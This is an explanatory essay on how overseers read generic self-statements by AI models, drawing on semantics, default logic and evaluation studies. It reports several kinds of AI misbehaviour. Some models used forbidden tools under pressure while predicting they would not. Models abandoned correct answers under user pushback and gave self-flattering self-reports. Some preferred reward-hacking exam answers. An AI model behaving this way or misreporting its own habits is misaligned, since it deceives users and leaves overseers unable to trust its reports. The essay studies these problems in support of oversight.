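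In the model, prevalence means what the speaker expects of the next case, which can differ from the past record. "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica" can be true if that is Mary's job, even if no such mail has ever come. An assistant could similarly write "I decline such requests" without ever having received one.

Suppose a reader thinks that assistants usually treat a given type of request the same way every time. Before reading the statement, this reader assigns a probability of 0.7 to the assistant never declining such requests, 0.1 to it declining 30 percent of them, and 0.2 to it always declining them. The reader therefore expects it to decline 23 percent of such requests (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.23).

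The statement multiplies each probability by the matching rate:

- Never: 0 × 0.7 = 0
- 30 percent of the time: 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03
- Always: 1 × 0.2 = 0.2

Dividing by the total, 0.23, gives new probabilities of 0, 0.13 and 0.87. The reader now expects the assistant to decline about 91 percent of such requests (0.3 × 0.13 + 1 × 0.87 = 0.91), while the true rate is 30 percent.

A speaker who follows the model would still slightly prefer the statement to silence, because it raises the probability the reader assigns to the true rate from 0.10 to 0.13. With λ at 2.47, the value Tessler and Goodman estimated from their data on animals, the speaker would choose the statement about 66 percent of the time.

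The model's speaker prefers the statement to silence, even though the statement leaves the reader's expectation much further from the truth. With silence, the reader would expect 23 percent, which is only seven points too low, whereas the statement makes the reader's expectation 61 points too high. The speaker prefers the statement because it considers only how strongly the reader believes in the exact true rate and ignores how far the reader's other beliefs are from that rate. A speaker who wanted to keep the reader's average expectation close to the truth would stay silent here.

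The size of the error depends heavily on the prior. Consider another reader, who also expects 23 percent on average but thinks that partial habits are common:

| Share of requests declined | All-or-nothing reader, before | All-or-nothing reader, after | Partial-habit reader, before | Partial-habit reader, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 30 percent | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
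| All | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Expected share | 23% | 91% | 23% | 54% |

The same sentence leads this second reader to expect 54 percent, which is still too high, but by 24 points instead of 61. The speaker has an equally strong reason to make the statement in both cases, since x/m is 0.30/0.23 for both readers.

The general rule follows from the listener's formula. If v is the variance of the prior, which measures how spread out the reader's beliefs are, then:

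Expected prevalence after the generic = m + v/m

For a given average, v is largest when the reader thinks the property must hold in every case or in none. After reading the generic, that reader expects a prevalence of 100 percent. If the reader is already certain of the prevalence, v is zero and the generic doesn't change the reader's estimate.

Under this rule, a reader who considered every prevalence from 0 to 100 percent equally likely would start with an average estimate of 50 percent and end at only 67. The model predicts 96 percent for purple feathers only if readers already believe that feather color is nearly uniform within a species. Readers have little reason to believe the same about mud, which would explain why the gap shrinks for "muddy feathers".

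Readers may have different expectations about how consistently a model behaves. Someone who thinks software follows fixed rules will expect a model to refuse a type of request always or never, and will read "I decline such requests" as close to a guarantee. Someone who has seen a chatbot answer the same question in different ways may think it more likely that the model declines only some of the time. Background affects how people judge generics in other fields. *Generics in science communication* found that psychologists rated generic statements of research findings as less credible than laypeople did.

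### How well the model predicts what people infer

Generics about dangerous properties provide one test of how listeners infer prevalence, because two accounts make opposite predictions about them. Van Rooij and Schulz say that people infer a higher prevalence from a generic than they require to accept it because they confuse how typical a property seems with how common it is. Dangerous properties seem especially typical, so on this account people should infer a higher prevalence from a generic about danger. Tessler and Goodman's model predicts a lower one, because dangerous properties are rare among animals and the model's prior reflects that.

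Cella and colleagues compared dangerous properties with other properties in their third study, which gave 229 adults sentences such as "Xs hide underground" and "Xs carry a deadly virus". People inferred a lower prevalence for the dangerous properties, as the model predicts. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Katsos and Stockall had found something similar with invented creatures called glippets. Children and adults who heard that "glippets love to play with fire" were less willing to say the same of a new glippet than those who heard that "glippets love to play with toys".

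The comparison between animals and people did not fit the model. In a supplementary study, Cella and colleagues told participants that three members of a group had a property and asked how widely they would generalize it. Participants generalized less for groups of people than for animals. If people expect human groups to be less uniform, the model predicts that they will also infer a lower prevalence from a generic about such a group, but the implied prevalence was the same for people and animals.

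The model's arithmetic makes this result harder to dismiss. The model treats one generic as equal to one random observation, so differences in the prior should matter more after a generic than after three observations. The two readers in the table would expect rates of about 99 and 90 percent after seeing three random requests declined, compared with 91 and 54 percent after the generic. The comparison is inexact because the supplementary participants did not see a random sample, but it suggests that the generic form itself pushes people toward high estimates, whatever they believed beforehand. If so, knowing that models behave inconsistently would protect an overseer less than the calculation above implies.

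### Whether the inference is a mistake

In the example, the all-or-nothing reader's estimate is off by 61 points, though the reader did not reason badly. Suppose the reader's prior is accurate, so out of every 100 assistants, 70 never decline, 10 decline 30 percent of the time, and 20 always decline. With the same value of λ, about 66 percent of the partial decliners and 97 percent of the consistent ones would write "I decline such requests". These roughly 7 partial decliners and 19 consistent ones together decline about 82 percent of the requests.

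A reader who expects 91 percent is therefore nine points too high on average. Most of the inference is justified, given which assistants tend to make such statements, and the error is large only for the few assistants that decline only some of the time. This should only partly reassure an overseer, because the assistants that behave inconsistently are often the ones that most need attention.

Reuter and colleagues defend readers in a similar way. People usually use a sentence when the prevalence is well above the minimum needed for it to count as true, so a listener who assumed the minimum would usually guess too low. In their analogy, someone texts a roommate to ask for "some apples, lemons and cookies". A roommate who came back with exactly one of each would have misunderstood, even though that may strictly satisfy the request.

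Cimpian and his colleagues had considered both this explanation and another, that listeners reason from what the speaker did not say. A speaker who meant only some lorches could have said "some lorches", so the listener concludes that the speaker meant nearly all. Reuter and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause. A speaker might choose a generic to suggest a deeper connection between lorches and purple feathers, which has little to do with how many lorches have them. The explanation also works poorly for "most", because no obvious weaker alternative would lead listeners to infer that "most" means much more than half.

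Acting cautiously on a generic doesn't prove that a reader has overestimated how common the behavior is, either. Neufeld and colleagues point out that a swimmer who knows shark attacks are very rare may still avoid sharks because an attack would be so bad. Similarly, an overseer who prepares for a dangerous behavior after reading a generic about it may have an accurate idea of how often it occurs.

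### The same gap with "most", "some" and "usually"

Whether the gap is unique to generics depends on how researchers measure acceptance. The original study's scoring works poorly for "most", which is strictly true at anything above 50 percent. Someone who understood it that way would answer "true" at 70 and 90 percent and score 80, the average of the two. People infer a similar percentage from "most", so the method could hide a gap. The problem is clearer with "at least one", which would score 50 despite being true at all five levels.

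Reuter and colleagues therefore asked some people directly for the minimum percentage that would make a sentence true, and asked others to estimate the percentage that the sentence implied. Each participant saw a generic statement and sentences with "all", "most", "usually", "typically" and "some". The researchers recruited 150 people for each of two studies, then excluded 36 from one and 46 from the other for not answering 100 percent for "all".

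In the study with ordinary properties, such as red feathers, the implied prevalence was about ten points above the minimum for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically". The generic showed a gap in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. In the study with dangerous properties, such as deadly red feathers, the gap was significant for all of these wordings, including the generic. The gap is therefore probably not unique to generics.

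Hoicka and colleagues found a similar equivalence in 2021 when they asked people about new members of an invented group, the Zarpies. People who heard "Zarpies sleep in tall trees" expected a new Zarpie to do so too, and so did people who heard "Most Zarpies sleep in tall trees".

When asked directly for a minimum prevalence, people set a higher one for the generic than for "most", "usually" or "typically", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they accept generics on modest evidence. The question may have led them to treat the sentence as a definition with a strict cutoff, whereas the true-or-false task is closer to how people react to a sentence in conversation. In both the 2010 experiments and the later ones, people inferred a higher prevalence from the generic than from "most", so the claim that readers take generics to cover nearly all cases is better supported than the claim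 that they need little evidence to accept them.

A gap between acceptance and inference misleads listeners only if speakers choose sentences that they would accept but that imply too much. The speaker in Tessler and Goodman's model can only say the generic or stay silent, but real speakers have many other options. In the example, the assistant could write "I sometimes decline such requests", which is true of any rate above zero. This would rule out "never" for the all-or-nothing reader and raise the probability that this reader assigns to the true rate from 0.10 to 0.33, compared with 0.13 for the generic.

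Reuter and colleagues tested such choices in a later paper, *Generics and Quantified Generalizations*. When the situation was neutral or cooperative, speakers reliably chose sentences that implied a prevalence close to the actual one. When their goals conflicted with the listener's, many chose sentences that were strictly true but likely to mislead. The risk that a generic self-explanation will mislead readers therefore depends partly on whether the model selects wording based on what readers will infer, or only on whether the statement is acceptable.

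## Generic statements in what models say about themselves

Suppose someone asks a model whether a food stall in Riyadh is likely to sell pork dumplings, and the model answers no because "pork is not commonly eaten there". It explains its choice in a driving dilemma by saying "one should not take active measures". When a user asks whether it can be talked out of a correct answer, it replies "I do not give in to pushback".

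A reader could use any of these general statements to predict later answers. But the first is about what people eat, the second about right conduct, and the third about the model itself, so they support different conclusions and different evidence would count against them.

### Facts, principles and habits

| Statement | Subject | What follows directly | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
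| "Pork is not commonly eaten there" | The world | Other conclusions about food in that place | Evidence that people there often eat pork |
| "One should not take active measures" | Right conduct | Conclusions about what someone ought to do | A moral argument, or a case where following it would clearly be wrong |
| "I do not give in to pushback" | The model's behavior | Predictions about what the model will do when users object | A record of the model giving in too often |

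To predict the model's next answer from the statement about pork, a reader has to assume that the model will rely on the same fact again. If the model later answers that a stall in Riyadh probably sells bacon sandwiches, the statement about pork is still true. The second answer only gives the reader a reason to doubt that this fact explained the first one. (The word "commonly" gives a rough quantity, so the sentence is not strictly a generic. "People there don't eat pork" is one, and the same points apply to it.)

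Failing to follow a principle doesn't refute it, just as a boy crying doesn't refute "boys don't cry". GPT-5.2's inconsistency in the driving dilemma is evidence about GPT-5.2, not about whether its principle is right. Similarly, the rule "bishops move diagonally", an example from Tessler and Goodman, is true because of what a bishop is in chess, however badly someone plays.

Of the three, a record of the model's conversations can refute only the habitual statement, and it is hard to decide how many lapses that would take.

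Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give "I am honest" and "my accuracy on math questions is about 70%" as examples of self-descriptions that sum up behavior over many inputs. A researcher can check the accuracy claim by comparing its number with the share of math questions the model answers correctly. To check "I am honest" or "I do not give in to pushback", the researcher first has to decide how many exceptions the sentence allows.

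### Which situations a habitual statement covers

A habitual statement about a model generalizes over situations, just as "Mary smokes after work" generalizes over evenings:

Gen s [s is a relevant situation in which a user objects to the model's answer] [the model keeps its answer in s]

Readers must again decide which cases are "relevant". When a user objects because the model has made a mistake, the model should change its answer. A charitable reader will therefore apply "I do not give in to pushback" only to correct answers. Blandfort and Pawar do the same in their test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. The model answers a multiple-choice question, the user insists on a different option, and the researchers count how often the model abandons a correct answer. An evaluator who also counted corrected mistakes, or whose users kept arguing for ten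 messages, would get a different rate for the same sentence.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' preferences and values shift substantially with their deployment context, far more than with rewording or the order of the options. The shifts were concentrated in subjective decisions, such as those involving self-preservation, fairness between groups or trade-offs between harms, while decisions with an objective basis stayed stable. The neutral context produced its own pattern rather than an average of the others. A model's description of its habits could therefore be accurate for a plain chat window but wrong for the same model working as a tutor or a customer service agent.

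It is also less clear what "I" refers to. Mary is one person on successive evenings, but a model runs in many conversations at once, under different instructions and settings. Blandfort and Pawar counted the same model with reasoning on and with reasoning off as two entries. Claude Sonnet 5 answered one type of question about its record when reasoning was on but refused when it was off.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken point out that "birds fly" can be "doubly generic", because it generalizes over both birds and occasions on which a bird might fly. "AI assistants decline such requests" likewise generalizes over assistants and requests. "I decline such requests" seems to generalize only over requests, but if "I" covers several configurations of a model, the sentence generalizes over those too.

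### Frequency, disposition or commitment

Even when the situations are clear, a reader can take "I do not give in to pushback" in three ways:

- **Frequency:** when users object, the model nearly always keeps its answer. Counting conversations is the way to check this.
- **Disposition:** the model would keep its answer if a user objected. This can be true of a model that no user has ever challenged, and checking it means creating the challenge.
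- **Commitment:** the model, or the company behind it, undertakes that it will keep its answer. If the model gives in, it has broken the commitment, but the commitment still existed.

A model's statement about itself can be true as a claim about frequency but false as a claim about disposition. Suppose users have challenged a model 100 times and it kept its answer 95 times, but almost all of them gave up after one message. If the model gives in whenever someone persists, it has usually kept its answer when challenged, but it isn't disposed to do so with persistent users. The frequency is useful to an overseer estimating how many errors ordinary users will cause next week, while someone worried about determined attackers needs to know the disposition.

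Tessler and Goodman's experiments on habitual statements show how people understand such sentences about other people. In one, 150 participants read that someone had done something three times in a given period, and then agreed or disagreed with the matching habitual statement. When someone had gone to the movies three times in a year, 81 percent agreed that the person goes to the movies, but only 45 percent agreed that someone who had played the banjo three times in two years plays the banjo. Even when someone had worn a watch three times in the past week, at least a tenth of participants disagreed that the person wears a watch.

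How often a person does something explained, on its own, about a third of the variation in agreement. Tessler and Goodman's model, which compares that frequency with how often other people do the same thing, explained 89 percent. If readers judge AI models the same way, their beliefs about other models will affect which statements they accept. Someone who thinks that chatbots give in half the time may accept "I do not give in to pushback" from a model that gives in one time in ten.

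A further experiment added news from the previous day. Participants read, for example, that Bill had smoked three times in the past month. Some also read that he had bought a pack of cigarettes yesterday, and others that he had quit. With the past record unchanged, agreement with the habitual statement averaged 85 percent across 21 activities without news, 90 percent after news that made the activity more likely, and 29 percent after news such as quitting. Tessler and Goodman also asked a separate group how often the person would do the activity in future. Their model explained 93 percent of the variation when it used these predictions, compared with 3 percent when it used the past frequency.

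So people don't treat a habitual statement as a count of past events. The experiment cannot show whether they take it to describe a disposition or a commitment, because quitting smoking changes both, as well as how often the person is expected to smoke. It suggests that a habitual statement about a model could suddenly become false. If a developer retrains a model to comply with a type of request it used to decline, "I decline such requests" is no longer a good guide to its behavior, even though the model declined them in every logged conversation.

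Pres and colleagues note that developers can train a model to describe its behavior correctly, or train it to behave as it describes. If a model says "I do not give in to pushback" but does give in, the developer should correct the sentence if it is a description and the behavior if it is a commitment. Pres and colleagues suggest using models' favorable reports about themselves as training targets, which treats them as commitments. A developer could then have good reason to leave an inaccurate statement in place while training continues, and anyone who reads it as a description in the meantime will predict the wrong behavior.

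### Three borderline sentences

Real explanations often mix facts, principles and habits. To sort them, it helps to ask whether a log of the model's conversations would be evidence for or against a sentence, and whether, after a lapse, we would say that the sentence was false or that the model had done something wrong.

The opening phrase of "As an AI assistant, I don't give medical advice" presents the statement as a rule for assistants in general, which applies to this model because it is an assistant. If the log contains medical advice, readers will naturally conclude that the model broke the rule. The sentence is therefore closer to a principle than a description of a habit, despite the "I" and the present tense. But a user who wants to know what will happen if they describe a rash will probably read it as a prediction.

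**"I am designed to decline such requests."** This describes what the developers intended. A smoke alarm that fails to go off was still designed to detect smoke, and a model that complies with half of these requests may still have been designed to decline them. The log is evidence about whether the design worked. To predict a refusal from this statement, the reader also has to assume that the design worked.

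**"I tell users the truth."** This is a habitual statement because the log clearly bears on it, but its truth may depend on situations that the log leaves out. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. One preference they found, which they call covert sycophancy, is to avoid questions where an honest answer would be helpful but unwelcome. A model with this preference could be truthful in every answer it gives. The statement would then be true of the questions the model answers, but it would mislead a reader who also expects the model to take on awkward questions when it has a choice.

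### How often models write generics

No published study appears to have counted the generics in models' self-explanations, so the claim that models explain themselves in generics is based on examples and indirect evidence.

One reason to expect generics is that explaining a particular answer usually requires a general premise. *GenericsKB* (2020), which describes a large collection of generic sentences, notes that good explanations "typically use generic sentences". In its example, storms can cause a forest fire because storms can produce lightning and lightning can start fires. This supports the expectation that models will give general facts as reasons, but it is less relevant to statements of principles and habits. Also, a program assembled these explanations from existing sentences to support a given answer, so they are not a model's account of itself.

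Better evidence exists about how models write when they summarize research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: replacing a claim about a specific or quantified group with a generic, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One trial, for example, found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, leaving out the dose, the period and the comparison.

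Overall, the odds that a summary contained at least one of these broad conclusions were twice as high as for the original abstracts. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts'.

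These figures combine all three ways of broadening a conclusion, so they don't show how many of the sentences were generics. The paper gives separate counts for four older models. When GPT-4 Turbo summarized 200 abstracts, it introduced a generic where the original had none in 51 cases and removed one that the original had in 17. The counts were 53 and 20 for LLaMA 2, 31 and 13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 13 and 12 for Claude 2. Three of the four clearly tended to add generics, while Claude 2 added about as many as it removed.

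Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary. The number of DeepSeek's medical summaries that contained one rose from 46 to 87 out of 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its number fell from 31 to 24. Separate counts for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo suggest that this happened partly because the instruction led both models to remove about half as many of the generics already in the abstracts. It didn't lead either model to introduce more. An overseer who asks a model to explain itself accurately may therefore not get more carefully limited statements, although nobody has tested this for self-explanations.

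All of these models are now several generations old, and summarizing a paper differs from describing oneself. A summarizing model is given the sample size and the dose and leaves them out, whereas a model that writes "I do not give in to pushback" usually has no record of how often it has given in. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that human raters encourage broad claims during training by preferring confident and widely applicable answers. If they are right, the same training would encourage broad claims in self-explanations too. If the generics instead come from compressing a long text, the findings are weaker evidence about self-explanations.

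### What models' reports about themselves predict

A habitual statement, however it is worded, is useful to an overseer only if it carries information about the model that makes it. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether such statements do so between June and August 2026, using nine evaluations of behaviors such as sycophancy, lying under pressure, discrimination and blackmail. They tested twelve models, counting three twice because they ran both with and without reasoning.

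Each evaluation has several conditions. For sycophancy, the conditions are academic subjects, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject when a user objects. The researchers described the situation to the model and asked in how many "out of 100 situations like this" it would change its answer. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across conditions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behavior. They gave a model a score of 0 if it predicted the same number for every condition.

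| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself, with a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, with the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
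| Other models, asked about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

When models had only a description, their reports about themselves had almost no relation to where they misbehaved. Giving them the exact questions improved the predictions, but asking about AI agents in general predicted misbehavior at least as well, and other models' answers about themselves predicted it even better. A model's answers matched its own behavior barely better than they matched other models' behavior, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.25. Blandfort and Pawar call self-reports "generic" in this sense, not the linguistic one, and the models in these tests answered with percentages.

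The two senses are connected, though. If "I decline such requests" mostly reflects what a model has learned about AI assistants, it means something closer to "AI assistants decline such requests". A reader who takes it as a description of one model's habits will assume that someone has checked that model's behavior, but it may only be a generic statement about assistants with "I" as its subject.

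Results from PropensityBench, one of the nine evaluations, show how little readers can learn from such a statement. The evaluation puts an agent under increasing pressure and records whether it uses a forbidden tool. All twelve entries predicted that they would almost never use it. This was correct in every test condition for GPT-5.5, with and without reasoning, and for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning. The other nine used the tool about 42 percent of the time on average. An overseer who had only the predictions could not have told the two groups apart.

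A habitual statement can be true despite many exceptions. At a rate of 42 percent, these nine entries taken together refrain more often than not, so "I do not use forbidden tools" would satisfy Cohen's absolute condition, even though "In 0 out of 100 situations" is plainly false. Blandfort and Pawar asked for a number, which removed the room for exceptions that would have made the denial easier to defend.

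The models also erred in their own favor. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On test questions, they predicted accuracy 7 points higher for themselves.

The models' predictions also depended on how the researchers described the behavior. In the reward hacking evaluation, an exam offers the most points for an answer that the model believes is wrong. When the question only outlined this situation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would take the points 75 percent of the time. When the question spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to zero. DeepSeek V4 Flash's prediction fell from 44 to 8 percent. Both versions asked about frequency, but the models' answers changed with how bad the behavior sounded. We would expect this if the models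 treated the question as one about what they ought to do. Training that discourages admissions of bad behavior could produce the same pattern. In either case, the answer is closer to a principle than to the frequency the overseer asked for.

Larger models were not detectably better at predicting themselves. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on each model's own measured behavior. The training improved the models' predictions of that behavior but also changed the behavior itself, so their new reports partly described how they had behaved before training. Similarly, Tessler and Goodman's participants would reject "Bill smokes" after learning that he had quit.

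Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible explanation for this difficulty. When a model processes a prompt, its response is represented somewhere in the computation, so training could connect a self-report to it, but no single computation represents a rate across many contexts. If that is correct, "I would refuse this request" should be easier for a model to get right than "I refuse such requests".

The correlation measures only whether a model's estimates are higher for the conditions in which a behavior is more common, so a model that got its overall rate right but gave the same figure for every condition would still score 0. The evaluations also differ in how much a model's behavior is specific to that model. On tests of academic knowledge, models do worst in mostly the same subjects, so a good account of AI models in general is almost as useful as self-knowledge.

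### Evidence that some self-reports are accurate

Other research is more encouraging. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code, without describing the behavior in the training data. The models could still describe it. One trained on insecure code wrote, "The code I write is insecure."

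That report is hard to explain by a general picture of AI assistants, because people don't usually describe assistants as writing insecure code. The model must have picked up something about its own training. But Betley and colleagues asked whether models could name a trait that training had made prominent, while Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a behavior occurs. A model could be right that it writes insecure code and still be unable to predict which requests will get safe code. Its report would then be a true habitual statement that doesn't help an overseer predict the exceptions.

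Preferences can predict some behavior too. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Katarina Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. "I care about animal welfare" might therefore help a reader predict which charity a model recommends, without showing that the model will work harder on a task that benefits animals.

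Wang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that models have stable tendencies they could report, and that their preferences become stronger and more coherent as they become more capable. The experiments measured these preferences from the models' choices, so the results do not show that models can describe them. Where a stated preference does match behavior, Blandfort and Pawar would still ask whether a description of AI assistants in general would have predicted the behavior equally well. They argue that earlier studies, including Slama and colleagues', lacked that comparison.

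## From a general reason to a prediction about a new case

"All birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" entail that Tweety flies, whatever else we learn about Tweety. If the first premise is instead "birds fly", the conclusion is a default inference. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we can withdraw the conclusion and keep both premises.

Logicians call reasoning with defaults non-monotonic, because an extra premise can remove a conclusion. In deductive logic, extra premises never do.

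An overseer who reads "I decline such requests" and predicts a refusal is making a default inference. (A stricter rule, which some researchers give to annotators, is to predict only what an explanation entails.)

### Reiter's default rule

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter developed a logic for these inferences in the late 1970s. Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default*, describes their general pattern as "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume...". In his system, "birds fly" becomes a rule with three parts:

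- Prerequisite: Tweety is a bird.
- Justification: Tweety flies.
- Conclusion: Tweety flies.

If we know the prerequisite and have no evidence that the justification is false, we may infer the conclusion. The "justification" here is a claim that has to be consistent with what we know, not evidence for the conclusion. In simple rules like this one, it is the same as the conclusion, so we conclude that a bird flies unless something we know rules that out.

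Suppose we learn that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies. It follows that Tweety doesn't fly, so the justification fails and we can no longer use the rule for Tweety, though we can still use it for the next bird. Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979) therefore treats default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn.

"Penguins don't fly" is also a generic, though, and if we turn it into a default rule, the two rules conflict. Whichever rule we apply first blocks the other, so Reiter's logic allows either "Tweety flies" or "Tweety doesn't fly".

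Most people would choose the penguin rule because a rule about a narrower category overrides a conflicting rule about a broader one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls the Specificity Principle. Penguins are a kind of bird, so "penguins don't fly" takes priority. Likewise, if a model says "I answer questions about medication" and "I don't recommend doses", an overseer should use the narrower statement to predict its answer to a question about doses.

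Specificity cannot settle every conflict. In a standard example, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Neither category contains the other, so a skeptical reasoner draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist. An overseer can face the same problem if a model says "I follow the operator's instructions" and "I tell users the truth", and an operator then instructs it to hide a fee. Unless the overseer knows which statement takes priority, they cannot predict from the two statements whether the model will hide the fee.

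It can also be unclear which other expectations an exception should change. Penguins are unusual birds because they don't fly, but we still expect them to have wings. Some formal systems don't support that conclusion, a defect that logicians call the drowning problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one proposal is to stop expecting only the properties causally linked to flight, such as strong forelimb muscles.

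People are often cautious about applying a general statement to a particular case. Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite experiments in which people resisted default inferences about individuals that had already broken some other default rule. An overseer who catches a model giving in to pushback may similarly stop believing its statement "I cite my sources". That would make sense if one cause, such as a tendency to please users, could produce both failures. Otherwise, giving in to pushback is weak evidence about whether the model cites its sources.

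### Why nobody can list every exception

If we know only that Tweety is a bird, a default rule lets us conclude that Tweety flies, because we can assume that Tweety is not an exception until we learn otherwise. We could not conclude this from a universal statement that lists the exceptions, such as "every bird that is not a penguin, an ostrich, a fledgling and so on can fly". Reiter pointed out that even if the list were complete, we would first have to establish that Tweety is none of these.

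The list of exceptions would not be complete anyway. In 1982 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky argued that logic was unsuited to common sense, because anyone can think of more exceptions to "birds can fly", such as dead birds. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, replied in *A Bird Can Fly* (1982). He agreed that a list invites endless additions, including exceptions that no one has heard of yet, and called this the qualification problem. Exceptions can also have exceptions. He noted that an ostrich might fly if gravity were low enough and the air dense enough.

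McCarthy's solution was to say that a bird can fly unless something prevents it, and then to assume that as few things are prevented from flying as the known facts allow. Each new obstacle can go into the database as a separate fact, without changing the original rule.

The qualification problem is at least as hard for a language model. Whether it declines a request may depend on the request's wording and language, the operator's instructions, the length of the conversation, and combinations of these that nobody has tried. A model could list its most important exceptions, but readers would still need a default assumption for cases the list leaves out.

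Working out an exception after seeing it is easier. *ABD* (2026) gives eleven leading models a default rule and small invented worlds in which some cases break it, and asks for a rule that picks out the abnormal cases. Among valid answers, the benchmark favors those that mark the fewest cases as abnormal. Stronger models soon reach the maximum score on validity, so the benchmark needs this second criterion to tell them apart. Overseers need a similar criterion, because someone who calls every failed prediction an exception can keep believing "I decline such requests" whatever the model does.

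### Three steps that can fail

Suppose a user asks an assistant how many sleeping pills to take. The assistant declines and explains, "I don't advise people on doses of prescription drugs." An overseer then considers a new message, in which a nurse asks the assistant to check her conversion of a prescribed dose from milligrams to milliliters. The overseer predicts another refusal, which depends on three steps:

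1. The new case lies within the intended scope of the statement.
2. The model classes the case as the overseer does.
3. The model applies the stated reason to the case.

The statement may have been about people choosing their own dose. If so, it doesn't cover the nurse's message, and the assistant can help her without making an exception. The overseer read the statement too broadly.

Suppose the statement does cover nurses. The overseer sees a request for advice about a dose, but the assistant may treat the same message as a request to check some arithmetic. They would then agree on the rule but disagree about whether it applies to this message.

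Even if the assistant classifies the message as a request for dosing advice, it may still help. The hospital that runs the assistant may have given it a more specific rule to support nursing staff, which would create an exception to the explanation. Or the stated reason may have played no part in the original refusal, and the assistant declined because the user sounded distressed. In that case, the explanation would be false.

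In the driving dilemma that Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, the prediction probably failed at this last step. Swerving was an "active measure" in both versions, and the numbers on each side stayed equal when the researchers swapped the men and the women. The principle therefore seems to have covered the second case, and it is hard to see how the model could have classed swerving differently there.

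How an overseer should respond depends on which step failed. If the problem is scope, the explanation needs clearer limits. If the problem is classification, the overseer needs to know what the model counts as "advice". The overseer could ask the model in a separate conversation whether the nurse's message qualifies, though the answer would be another self-explanation. To test whether the model applies the reason at all, the overseer could remove the signs of distress from the original message and see whether the model still declines.

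A universal statement would remove only some of these doubts. "I never advise anyone on doses" covers nurses, but the assistant could still classify the message as arithmetic. It could also break its own rule, which would make the statement false. To be sure from "All birds fly" that Tweety flies, a reader must already know that the statement is true and that Tweety is a bird. An overseer usually has to take the general statement on trust and judge whether the new case fits it.

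Small doubts about each step add up. Suppose each step has a 90 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. If any step fails, the assistant might still refuse for an unrelated reason, say 30 percent of the time. The chance of a refusal is then 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.3, or about 81 percent, so an overseer who is 90 percent sure of each step should be less than 90 percent sure of the prediction.

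### Whether the cases that overseers see are unusual

A default inference is reasonable when the reasoner has no sign that the case is unusual. The absence of a sign is stronger evidence if the reasoner would have noticed one. Reiter discusses an airline schedule that lists no direct flight between two cities. We conclude that there is none because we assume the schedule is complete. If the schedule were partial, the same inference would be unsafe.

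People know most of the exceptions to "birds fly" and can recognize a penguin or an ostrich, so they can infer that a bird that looks ordinary probably flies. Nobody has a comparable list of exceptions for a language model, and a request that looks ordinary to a person may be one of the model's exceptions.

How a case reaches an overseer can be evidence that the case is unusual. A random sample of everyday conversations will contain mostly ordinary ones, but overseers also read conversations that a filter has flagged and prompts that testers wrote to make the model misbehave. Predicting a refusal in these cases from the statement "I decline such requests" is like predicting that a bird flies because birds fly, after learning that it lives in a zoo's enclosure for flightless birds.

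As a hypothetical example, a model's general statement about itself could match its behavior in 98 percent of ordinary cases but only 50 percent of unusual ones.

| Where the cases come from | Share that are unusual | How often the default prediction is right |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | 2% | 97% |
| Cases chosen for review | 60% | 69% |

The statement and the model are the same in both rows. An overseer who found the statement reliable in everyday use would be wrong about nearly a third of the cases chosen for review.

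Cases chosen for review can still be typical in the ways that matter. An auditor might select every request about sedatives because the subject is dangerous, and most of those requests could be typical of the ones the model says it declines. The model's general statement is a less reliable basis for prediction when people choose cases because the model seemed likely to fail on them. For those cases, an overseer who has a record of the model's behavior in similar flagged cases should use that record instead, because it is more specific.

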